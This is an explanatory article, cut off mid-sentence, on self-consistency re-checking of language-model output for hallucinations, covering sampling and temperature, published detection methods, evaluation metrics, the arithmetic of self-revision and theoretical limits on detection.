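# Self-consistency re-checking of text written by language models: what it catches, what it misses and what it breaks

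## Checking a sentence by writing it again: the procedure and its measures

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as, roughly, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. One family of checks for hallucinations needs no encyclopedia or search engine. In these re-checks, a model writes a sentence again or answers a question about it, and a person or, more often, another program compares the result with the original. Disagreement between the two is a sign of error, and the sentence can then be kept, removed or changed.

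The method assumes that a model will write a fact it learned well in much the same way each time, while an invented detail will vary between attempts. The value of a re-check depends on how many real errors it catches and how many new ones it introduces.

### How a model draws its words

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives two examples. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of the probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so whichever word is picked may well be wrong.

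Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens this distribution before the draw. If $p_i$ is the model's own probability for token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws from

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities don't change. In an invented example, a model completing a birth date gives 1955 a probability of 60%, 1960 30% and 1957 10%. At $T = 0.5$ these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At $T = 0$, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token, here 1955. Lowering the temperature makes a model more repetitive but not necessarily more accurate. If the true year is 1957, it makes the right answer rarer.

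Above temperature 0, two runs differ because the model samples tokens at random, and one different token early on can change the rest of the text, since every later token depends on it. At temperature 0, two runs should be identical, but often they aren't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to the load on the server. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. That order can change with the number of requests the server handles together, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks.

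Users of some current models cannot set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic had already ruled out non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Reasoning models generally don't accept such settings either, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Anyone re-checking text from these models has to use the level of randomness the provider has chosen.

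### The four steps, worked through on one sentence

In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), whose ChatProtect system automates the procedure, give an example in which a model writes a short description of William T. Freeman, a professor at MIT. After an opening sentence about his research, the model writes, "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." Asked to supply that sentence again, it writes, "He was born in 1960." The two years contradict each other, and both are wrong, since Freeman was born in 1957.

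The first step is to choose which sentences to check. The simplest policy is to check every sentence in turn, as ChatProtect does. The number of calls to the model then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but each call also includes the prefix (everything before the sentence being checked), so the total amount of text to process grows with the square of the length. Checking only the sentences where the model was unsure takes fewer calls, but it requires the token probabilities, which many providers do not give. Manakul and colleagues describe two scores that use these probabilities for a sentence of $J$ tokens: the average of $-\log p$ over all the tokens, and the largest single value, which belongs to the least likely token. The second seems the better guide for a sentence like Freeman's, because the doubtful part is a date and the words around it are easy to predict.

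A sentence is also often too large a unit to check at once. The Freeman sentence contains a date and a place, and only the date is in doubt. Mündler and colleagues use a small extraction program to split each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object, and check these one by one. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) has the model itself list questions about its draft. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, one question might be when that war started and ended.

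The model then writes the sentence again, and the main decision is how much it gets to see. If it sees only the prefix, it may well continue with Freeman's career, which leaves nothing to compare. If it sees the draft and has to rephrase it, it will tend to preserve the meaning, including the wrong date. As a compromise, ChatProtect shows the model the prefix and a triple with a gap, (He; was born; _), and has it write a sentence that fills the gap.

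Dhuliawala and colleagues face the same problem with their questions and try several arrangements. In the "joint" arrangement, the model writes the questions and answers in a single pass with the draft in its context. Their worry is that a model that can see its own false statement may repeat it. In the "two-step" arrangement, the model answers the questions in a separate pass, without the draft. In the "factored" arrangement, it answers each question in a separate pass, so the answers cannot influence each other either.

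A third approach keeps the prompt the same and relies on random sampling. Manakul and colleagues produce the main answer at temperature 0, then draw 20 resamples (fresh outputs for the same prompt) at temperature 1.0 and compare each sentence of the main answer with all 20. Mündler and colleagues instead draw the draft at temperature 1.0 and, for the OpenAI models they use, write the second version at temperature 0. The two versions can still disagree, partly because the draft was sampled randomly and partly because the second prompt is worded differently. Alansari and Luqman similarly separate methods that collect many answers to one question from those that ask the question in several wordings.

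The comparison can be left to an entailment model, a model trained to judge whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. In Manakul and colleagues' version, each resample serves as the evidence and the sentence under test as the claim. If $z_e$ and $z_c$ are the entailment model's raw scores for "implies" and "contradicts", the probability of a contradiction is

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

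and the average over all resamples is the sentence's doubt score, between 0 and 1. The score for "neutral" drops out of the calculation.

The alternative is to put the question to a language model in plain words. Manakul and colleagues ask whether the resample supports the sentence, count a yes as 0 and a no as 1, and again take the average. Mündler and colleagues ask whether the two statements contradict each other, first for an explanation and then for a yes or no. The two wordings are not equivalent. Say that of five resamples about Freeman, two give 1955, two give some other year and one leaves his birth out. The silent one does not support the date, so the first wording yields a score of 3/5. It does not contradict the date either, so the second wording yields 2/5. A true but minor detail, of the kind most resamples would omit, should therefore fare worse under a test of support. (Manakul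 and colleagues also describe comparisons by similarity of wording, by word frequencies and by multiple-choice questions.)

The Freeman pair is easy to compare because nobody can be born in both 1955 and 1960. The pair is contradictory, so at least one of the sentences is false. The remaining step is to decide what to do about the contradiction.

| Action | Text afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
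| Keep the draft | Born on August 15, 1955, in the United States | The error stays |
| Replace it with the second version | Born in 1960 | A new error for the old one; the birthplace is lost |
| Cut the conflicting detail | Born in the United States | No error |
| Cut the whole sentence | (nothing) | No error; the birthplace is lost |

The check has found a real mistake, but choosing either version would leave a false date in the text, so ChatProtect removes the conflicting detail. It shows a model both sentences and tells it to remove the conflicting information and keep the rest. The resulting sentence says only that Freeman was born in the United States. ChatProtect then goes over the whole text again, three times in Mündler and colleagues' experiments, and drops any sentence still in conflict. It leaves sentences that pass unchanged. Dhuliawala and colleagues instead have the model rewrite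 the entire answer using the draft, the questions and the new answers. This can replace a wrong fact with a correct one, which deletion cannot do, but it also lets the model change sentences that were not in doubt.

The check would have missed the false date if the model had written 1955 both times, because the two versions would have matched. A wrong statement that a model repeats in every resample is called a self-consistent error.

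### Majority voting, and asking "is this correct?"

The term "self-consistency" has an older and narrower use, and the two are easy to mix up. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, apply it to a vote over whole answers. The model solves the same problem many times at a temperature above 0, writing out its reasoning each time. A program discards the reasoning, keeps the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and returns the most frequent:

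$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. If two of three solutions to a sum about selling eggs end at $18 and the other ends somewhere else, the vote returns $18. The reasoning behind it, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, is that many different routes lead to the right answer, while wrong routes tend to scatter. An outright majority is not necessary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right only 30% of the time and still wins the vote, because no single wrong answer comes up as often.

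A vote always produces an answer, while a re-check flags answers that may be wrong. With the invented probabilities above (60% for 1955, 30% for 1960, 10% for 1957), a large vote on Freeman's birth year would settle on 1955 and give no warning. A re-check that drew one more version at temperature 1 would disagree with a draft of 1955 in 40% of cases. Voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues note this restriction and suggest that the method could extend to free text if there were a way to judge whether two answers agree or contradict each other. The comparison step of a re-check makes this kind of judgement.

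Asking a model whether its answer is correct also differs from a re-check, because the model sees the draft and writes no second version to compare with it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show a model a question with an answer it proposed earlier, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "true", which they call P(True). In a variant that comes closer to a re-check, the model first sees several of its answers to the same question and then judges one of them. If the model then revises the answer without new evidence, tools or outside feedback, this is called intrinsic self-correction.

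### Measuring detection and measuring revision

Suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences are false, and a check flags 150 of the false ones and 100 true ones, which are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, here 150/250, or 60%. Recall is the share of false sentences that the check flags, here 150/200, or 75%. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is 0.67 here.

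Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. In a better text, with only 40 false sentences in 1,000, the same check still catches 75% of the false sentences, or 30, and still flags one in eight of the true ones, or 120. Only 30 of the 150 flagged sentences are false, so precision falls to 20%.

The human labels in the two studies also refer to different things, so their figures should not be compared directly. Manakul and colleagues label sentences as accurate or inaccurate, so recall in their tests is the share of inaccurate sentences found. Mündler and colleagues label pairs of sentences as contradictory or not, so their precision and recall describe how well a model recognises a contradiction once the pair exists. A false sentence that the model wrote the same way twice forms no contradictory pair, so it does not count as a miss.

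Most checks give each sentence a doubt score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a sentence counts as doubtful. AUROC measures a check without requiring that choice. It is the chance that a randomly picked false sentence gets a higher doubt score than a randomly picked true one. If three false sentences score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two true ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the false sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Alansari and Luqman report that most work on detecting hallucinations uses this measure. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a check with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms on a text with few mistakes. Manakul and colleagues instead use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), where guessing scores the share of sentences that belong to the class to be found.

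Revision needs measures of its own, because noticing an error and repairing it are separate achievements. An answer that goes through a revision has four possible fates: right stays right, right becomes wrong, wrong becomes right, or wrong stays wrong. Changing Freeman's 1955 to 1960 belongs under the last of these, even though the text has changed. The harm rate $h$ is the share of initially right answers that the revision makes wrong. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right. If a share $a$ of the answers was right at the start, then

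$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - a)\,r - a\,h$$

Suppose a revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right to begin with, it repairs 60 and spoils 40, a net gain of 20. If 900 are right, it repairs 30 and spoils 45, a net loss of 15. The more accurate the first draft, the lower the harm rate must be for a second pass to produce a net gain.

Deletion does not fit this scheme, since a deleted sentence is neither right nor wrong. A check could reach an error rate of zero by deleting everything, so tests on longer text also need to count what remains. Dhuliawala and colleagues count the correct and incorrect items in a list separately, before and after revision. Mündler and colleagues call a sentence informative if it produces no contradiction when the model writes it again, and divide the number of informative sentences after revision by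 the number before. This ratio can exceed 100%. Freeman's sentence would count as a gain on this measure if the shortened version passed another re-check, even though it contains one detail fewer.

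## What agreement and disagreement can prove in theory

A contradictory pair, such as the 1955 and 1960 given for Freeman's birth, proves that at least one version is false, provided that both sentences are about the same man and the comparison program classified the pair correctly. It does not prove that the draft is false. If the model had written the true year, 1957, in the draft and 1960 in the second version, the two would still contradict each other.

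Agreement between two versions proves much less than disagreement. It suggests that the model assigns a high probability to the statement, which can still be false. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out that many factual hallucinations produce no internal contradiction.

A better way of comparing resamples would not remove this limit. Suppose the model and all its resamples are the same in two worlds, but Freeman was born in 1955 in one and in 1957 in the other. A rule that uses only the resamples has the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict on 1955, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. The rule can still correctly conclude that 1955 and 1960 cannot both be right, because that is true in both worlds.

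The two worlds would normally produce different models, because different facts lead to different training texts. Re-checks depend on this link between what is true and what a model repeats, which can be strong for one subject and weak for another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes self-consistency as a weak verifier "built from the model's own distribution", which can fail when many samples share the same misconception.

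### How often a false statement survives

Suppose a model makes a particular false statement with probability $q$ each time it writes the sentence. Resamples from the same prompt are independent draws, so the chance that all $m$ of them repeat the statement is

$$P(\text{no disagreement}) = q^m$$

With five resamples, a falsehood with $q = 0.3$ survives unchanged 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵ = 0.002), and one with $q = 0.9$ survives 59% of the time. The same formula applies to true statements. If a true statement has probability 0.6, at least one resample will disagree with it in 92% of cases (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92).

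A check that flags every sentence with a single disagreement would therefore flag most true statements of this kind. A more lenient rule reduces the false alarms but lets more errors through:

| Statement | Probability $q$ | Flagged if at least 1 of 5 resamples disagrees | Flagged if at least 3 of 5 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, weakly held | 0.3 | 99.8% | 84% |
| True | 0.6 | 92% | 32% |
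| False, strongly held | 0.9 | 41% | 0.9% |

Neither rule puts the three statements in the right order, because both flag the true statement more often than the strongly held false one. More resamples don't fix this, because as $m$ grows, the share that disagree approaches $1 - q$, which is 0.4 for the true statement and 0.1 for the strongly held false one. Going from 5 to 20 resamples halves the typical error in the estimate of $q$ (for $q = 0.6$, from about 0.22 to 0.11), but the false statement would still rank as safer even if $q$ were known exactly.

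Agreement cannot distinguish true statements from false ones with the same $q$. Take 1,000 statements with $q = 0.9$, of which 900 are true. All five resamples agree with about 531 of the true statements and 59 of the false ones, so the share of errors is 10% both before and after the check. A re-check can only sort statements by $q$, which helps to the extent that true statements tend to have a higher $q$ than false ones.

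*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested how well the scores from four detection methods, one of them adapted from SelfCheckGPT, separated right answers from wrong ones. It then tested how well they separated answers that depended on the form of the prompt from answers that did not. The scores matched consistency better than correctness.

An average value of $q$ can also make a check look better than it is. If half of the errors in a text have $q = 0.3$ and half have $q = 0.9$, the average is 0.6, which gives an estimated survival rate of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The true rate is 30%, and nearly all of the surviving errors are those with $q = 0.9$. Real errors seem to be mixed in this way. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that confidently repeated errors form a distinct group that is harder to detect, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of one class of confident errors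 persisted across ten resamples. If all errors in that class had the same $q$, that value would be about 0.96.

### A text of 100 sentences

The user of a check sees only which sentences it flagged and which it passed, not $q$. Suppose a text has 100 sentences, 20 of them false, and a check flags 60% of the false sentences and 15% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 12 | 24 |
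| Passed | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Half of the 24 alarms are false. Of the 76 sentences that pass, 8 are wrong, so their error rate is 10.5%, compared with 20% for all 100. An editor who looks up all 24 flagged sentences will find 12 errors, whereas 24 sentences chosen at random would contain about 5. The check is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look first, but deleting every flagged sentence would remove one true sentence for every false one.

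Running the same check again on the 76 passed sentences, with fresh resamples, would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than the 60% caught the first time, because the errors that the first run missed tend to be the ones the model repeats. In the mixed case above, with half of the errors at $q = 0.3$ and half at $q = 0.9$, a check that flags any disagreement among five resamples catches 70% of the errors on the first run. Almost all the remaining errors have $q = 0.9$, so the second run catches only 41% of them.

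### When a revision pays for itself

Instead of deleting a doubtful answer, a system can have the model revise it. With an initial accuracy of $a$, the revision spoils a share $ah$ of all answers and repairs a share $(1-a)r$, where $h$ is the harm rate and $r$ the recovery rate. This gives the formula for the change in accuracy from $a$ to $a'$:

$$a' - a = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls this "an exact accounting identity, not an empirical model". It holds for any set of answers for which someone has marked both versions by the same rule. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even harm rate:

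$$h^* = \frac{1-a}{a}\,r$$

If the initial accuracy is 0.90, the recovery rate is 0.35 and the harm rate is 0.05, revision gains 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035 and loses 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so accuracy falls to 0.89. Revision is seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy still falls because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. To avoid a net loss, the harm rate would have to be about 3.9% or lower.

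| Initial accuracy | Break-even harm rate if the revision repairs 35% of errors | Break-even harm rate if it repairs all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 100% |
| 75% | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.35% | 1.0% |

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, considers this effect especially relevant for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

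Accuracy before and after a revision is not enough to work out how often the revision spoils right answers and how often it repairs wrong ones. Reitich shows this with a result that Huang and colleagues published for GPT-4, where the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. The revision may have spoiled 8 answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 of the wrong ones. The first case would be a reason to abandon the revision, while the second would call for a way to protect the right answers, since the model could repair the wrong ones.

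Using a re-check to select which answers to revise could offer that protection. In the 100-sentence text, revising everything with $r = 0.35$ and $h = 0.05$ repairs 7 sentences and spoils 4, a net gain of 3. Revising only the 24 flagged sentences repairs 4.2 on average and spoils 0.6, a slightly larger net gain of 3.6 with about a quarter of the revisions. Half of the flagged sentences are wrong, so the break-even harm rate within that group equals the recovery rate.

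This calculation assumes that the two rates are the same for flagged sentences as for the rest, which is doubtful. A true sentence gets flagged because the model often writes something else in its place, so revising it may be more likely to make it false. As Zhang notes, detecting a wrong answer is a different task from predicting whether revising it will help, and an answer the model was unsure of may stay wrong after a second attempt.

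### Revising again and again

If one revision changes accuracy by a known amount, it is natural to ask where ten would lead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive an answer from two quantities. Their confidence level, $CL$, is the probability that a right answer stays right, or 1 minus the harm rate. Their critique score, $CS$, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, which is the recovery rate. Accuracy after round $t$ is then

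$$Acc_t = CL \cdot Acc_{t-1} + CS\,(1 - Acc_{t-1})$$

If both rates stay constant, there is one accuracy at which the gains and losses of a round cancel. Setting $Acc_t = Acc_{t-1}$ and solving gives

$$Upp = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS} = \frac{r}{h + r}$$

Subtracting $Upp$ from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the distance to this point by the same factor, $\alpha = CL - CS = 1 - h - r$. After $t$ rounds,

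$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t\,(Upp - Acc_0)$$

In the running example, $CL = 0.95$ and $CS = 0.35$, so $Upp = 0.35/0.40 = 0.875$ and $\alpha = 0.60$. Accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.890, 0.884 and 0.880 in three rounds and approaches 0.875 in the long run. A weaker model with the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 0.50 would rise to 0.65, 0.74 and 0.79 and approach the same limit, because the limit doesn't depend on initial accuracy.

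The name $Upp$ is short for "upper bound", but a model's accuracy can start above $Upp$, in which case it falls with every round. This restates the break-even condition that a revision helps exactly when $a < r/(h+r)$. Yang and colleagues show such a decline for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on school mathematics problems when the revision prompt was "Are you sure?"

Individual answers can keep changing after accuracy levels off. At the limit of 0.875, each further round on 1,000 answers changes about 44 from right to wrong and about 44 from wrong to right. The sets of answers after rounds ten and eleven are therefore equally accurate, but close to 90 answers have switched between right and wrong.

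The formula also shows how much an outside check could add. Suppose something reliable, such as an answer key, stops the revision as soon as an answer is right. Then $CL = 1$, and

$$Acc_t = 1 - (1 - CS)^t\,(1 - Acc_0)$$

which approaches 100%. With the same recovery rate of 0.35, accuracy would rise from 0.90 to about 0.99 in five rounds instead of falling to 0.877. Yang and colleagues conclude that intrinsic self-correction has a ceiling and that external feedback is the more promising direction.

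### Do the two rates stay constant?

The convergence formula holds only if both rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues argue that they should for any single question, because the model sees only its latest answer and the prompt doesn't show which round it is. They are right about the prompt, but the rate at which wrong answers are corrected could still change, because a careless slip in one round and a plausible misreading in the next may not be equally easy to repair.

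Averaging over questions creates a larger difficulty. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, and each revision repairs on average 60% of the 50 easy errors and 10% of the 50 hard ones. The first round repairs 35 errors, a recovery rate of 35%. That leaves 20 easy errors and 45 hard ones, of which the second round repairs 12 and 4.5 on average, or 25%. In the third round the rate falls to 18%. (These figures ignore any right answers that revision spoils.) The rate falls because most of the easy errors have been repaired, not because any single error has become harder to repair. Yang and colleagues' definitions allow for this, since they weight each question by how likely its answer is to be right or wrong at that round. The long-run accuracy is then the average of the limits for the individual questions, which need not equal the $Upp$ calculated from first-round averages.

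The paper tests the assumption by tracking $CL$ and $CS$ over several rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct, and reports that both were "nearly constant". This is direct evidence, but for one model. The paper also compares predicted and measured accuracy over five rounds, with eight models and eight sets of questions (though not every combination), and the curves agree closely. When the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct was set at values from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy was the same each time.

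However, an accuracy curve doesn't show very clearly whether the rates stay constant, especially when few answers are wrong. In the running example, a fall in the recovery rate from 35% to 25% in the second round would lower accuracy from 88.4% to 87.3%, which is easy to overlook on a graph.

Other results fit the assumption less well. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model's correction rate levelled off at 20% after the first round, while those of GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept rising through the third, to 68% and 61%. A constant recovery rate of 20% would have repaired about half of the errors in three rounds if no repaired answers went wrong again. The paper attributes the difference to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. The harm rate may also change between rounds. *Structure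 Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models got worse at verifying their own answers over repeated rounds and ended up breaking correct answers they had failed to recognise as correct.

Reitich tested whether rates measured on one set of problems predict the result on another. In one experiment, a Llama model supplied a worked solution to a Mistral model, which then solved the problem again. The problems were sums at five levels of complexity. When the mix of levels stayed the same, rates pooled over all levels predicted the new accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. When the new set contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

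Reitich then added a second step, in which a Qwen model checked and corrected the result, and multiplied the rates of the two steps to predict the combined result. For some kinds of problem the prediction was off by more than 10 points. These steps pass answers between different models, so they are not strictly re-checks, but re-checks have the same problem. Two wrong answers can have very different chances of being corrected, and a single average hides this. The convergence formula seems most reliable over a few rounds, on the same kind of question and with the same prompt used to measure the rates.

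### Formal limits without outside labels

The two-worlds argument at the start of this section covers a detector that receives only a model's output. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) also give the detector true statements. In their setup, a world is a set of true statements, and the detector has the set of possible worlds but no indication of which one is real. It receives the real world's statements one at a time, in some order that eventually includes all of them. It can also check, any number of times, whether the language model would produce a given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always answers correctly whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

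Their first theorem states that this is possible if and only if a program could eventually identify the real world from the true statements alone. An earlier result of Dana Angluin's implies that only a very limited range of collections of worlds meets that condition.

Suppose a model asserts every statement on an endless numbered list. In one possible world the whole list is true, and in each of the others only the first $n$ statements are, for some $n$. A detector has seen statements 1 to 50 confirmed and judges that the model makes no false statements. If it then sees only those 50 repeated, it must eventually change its answer, because the true statements may stop at 50. Statement 51 can then appear, and an unlucky order of examples can keep the detector switching forever.

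Examples of false statements remove the problem. By the second theorem, a detector that receives every possible statement, labelled true or false, can succeed for any countable collection of worlds. It only has to wait for a statement labelled false that the model also produces.

The first theorem implies that unlimited access to a model's output, even with a stream of true examples, does not guarantee that errors can be detected. The detector in the theorem lacks labelled errors, and drawing more resamples doesn't supply them. But the theorem covers only whether a statement occurs in the model's output, while a re-check measures how often it occurs. That frequency can still be a good clue in practice, though nothing guarantees it.

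The theorem's standard of success is also very different from a user's. A detector meets it by determining whether a model ever produces falsehoods, which current models almost certainly do, and doesn't have to identify which sentences are false. A detector that ranked false sentences as more doubtful than true ones 80% of the time would fail this standard but still be useful. Karbasi and colleagues take their negative result as strong evidence that detection is even harder in real applications, but it is hard to see how that follows for the narrower task of ranking sentences by doubt.

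A different set of theorems explains where the errors come from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. They turn such a model into a classifier: given a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, it accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above a threshold. In its simplest form, the theorem is

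$$err \;\geq\; 2\,err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $err$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $err_{iiv}$ is the error rate of the "Is-It-Valid" classifier. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term is tiny. A well-calibrated model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore often state false ones.

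The theorem gives no bound for the errors a re-check has to deal with, which are those the model actually wrote. Its inequality does imply that a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 10% misclassifies only about 5% of the mixture. This is relevant to re-checks because the classifier uses the model's own probability, which is the quantity that resampling estimates. But the errors in the mixture are random, and the model would hardly ever write most of them, whereas the errors it does write tend to be ones to which it assigns high probability.

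Kalai and colleagues' second bound concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors are the best case for a re-check because the model's guesses tend to vary between samples. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A model that guessed evenly among 365 dates would repeat the date in its draft in only 0.3% of resamples.

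The same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". A re-check could flag that answer, but a vote among the ten could not correct it because none of them gave the right answer, 1. Errors copied from the training data are harder still to catch. Kalai and colleagues note that base models may reproduce the many factual mistakes in large collections of text. If the same mistake occurs in many documents, the model can learn it as firmly as a fact, with a high $q$ and little variation between resamples.

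Such cases would remain even if a model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated. One in ten of the statements it makes with $q = 0.9$ would be false, and 59% of those would survive five resamples. Calibration would at least let the user judge how much to trust a repeated statement. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model is well calibrated, but they note that later training may move a model away from calibration. A model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten may then be right much less often than that.

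## Tests on labelled text: does disagreement find false sentences?

To measure how closely a model's consistency follows the truth, researchers usually take text that a model wrote, give each sentence a doubt score based on resamples, and compare the scores with true-or-false labels. They don't change the text, so the test shows only whether false sentences tend to get higher scores than true ones.

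### GPT-3 biographies with human labels

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT in 2023, and most later work starts from that test. They picked 238 articles, mostly about people, from the longest fifth of a collection of Wikipedia biographies, to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a Wikipedia-style passage on each subject, for a total of 1,908 sentences. Annotators judged 761 (40%) wholly wrong, 631 (33%) partly wrong and 516 (27%) accurate.

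Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained an error (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less well on how serious the error was (0.60). Where they disagreed, the more severe label counted.

The researchers then drew 20 resamples of each passage and compared them with the original in five ways. Two of these, the entailment model and the plain question to a language model, appeared in the first section. The other three are cruder:

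- **Similarity of wording.** A program finds the sentence in each resample that most resembles the one under test, and averages the similarity over all resamples.
- **Multiple-choice questions.** One program writes questions about the sentence. Another answers them twice, once from the original passage and once from a resample, and the score reflects how often the answers differ.
- **Word frequencies.** A program counts how often each word of the sentence occurs in the resamples and the original, and the rarest word sets the score.

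The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, in percent. This area is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding wholly false sentences (harder set) | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Similarity of wording | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 |
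| Word frequencies | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Question to a language model | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (average) | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (least likely token) | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 |

Guessing scores 73.0 at finding false sentences, because nearly three quarters of the sentences are false. The best method scores 93.4, which covers 76% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. For finding true sentences, it covers 55%. Averaged over the thresholds, about two thirds of the sentences it ranks as safest are true, so an editor who trusted them would accept roughly one false sentence for every two true ones.

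The harder set leaves out 32 passages in which every sentence was wholly false, usually because GPT-3 had made up the entire biography. A method must then pick out wholly false sentences from true and partly false ones, and the best method gets only a third of the way from random guessing to a perfect score. Some of the drop from the full set occurs because a method is now penalized for giving partly false sentences high scores. But the drop also suggests that many of the easy successes in the full set came from passages about people GPT-3 had almost no information about.

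The two best methods beat GPT-3's own token probabilities on all three tasks. The three cruder methods don't always beat them. For finding false sentences, scoring each sentence by its least likely token works better than any of those three and needs no resamples.

The researchers also replaced the resamples with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article. The score for false sentences hardly changed (93.6), so the resamples were about as useful as the encyclopedia there. The score for true sentences rose from 67.1 to 73.1, and the score on the harder set rose from 53.2 to 65.3. Resamples are therefore a weaker substitute for evidence when a passage mixes true and false sentences, as the passages editors check normally do.

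Fewer than 20 resamples may be enough. When the researchers averaged the scores over each passage, the averages had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels using 20 resamples and 0.76 using four.

### Grouping resamples by meaning

Simply counting different answers treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by measuring how much the meanings of a model's answers vary. They aim to detect errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. For example, when asked the same question repeatedly, one model sometimes named the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one.

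The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, at temperature 1.
2. A program sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The program adds up the probability of each group and calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. If the model's token probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can stand in for $P(c)$, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

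Suppose a model answers ten times when William T. Freeman was born. Six answers mean 1955, three mean 1960 and one means 1957. The entropy is

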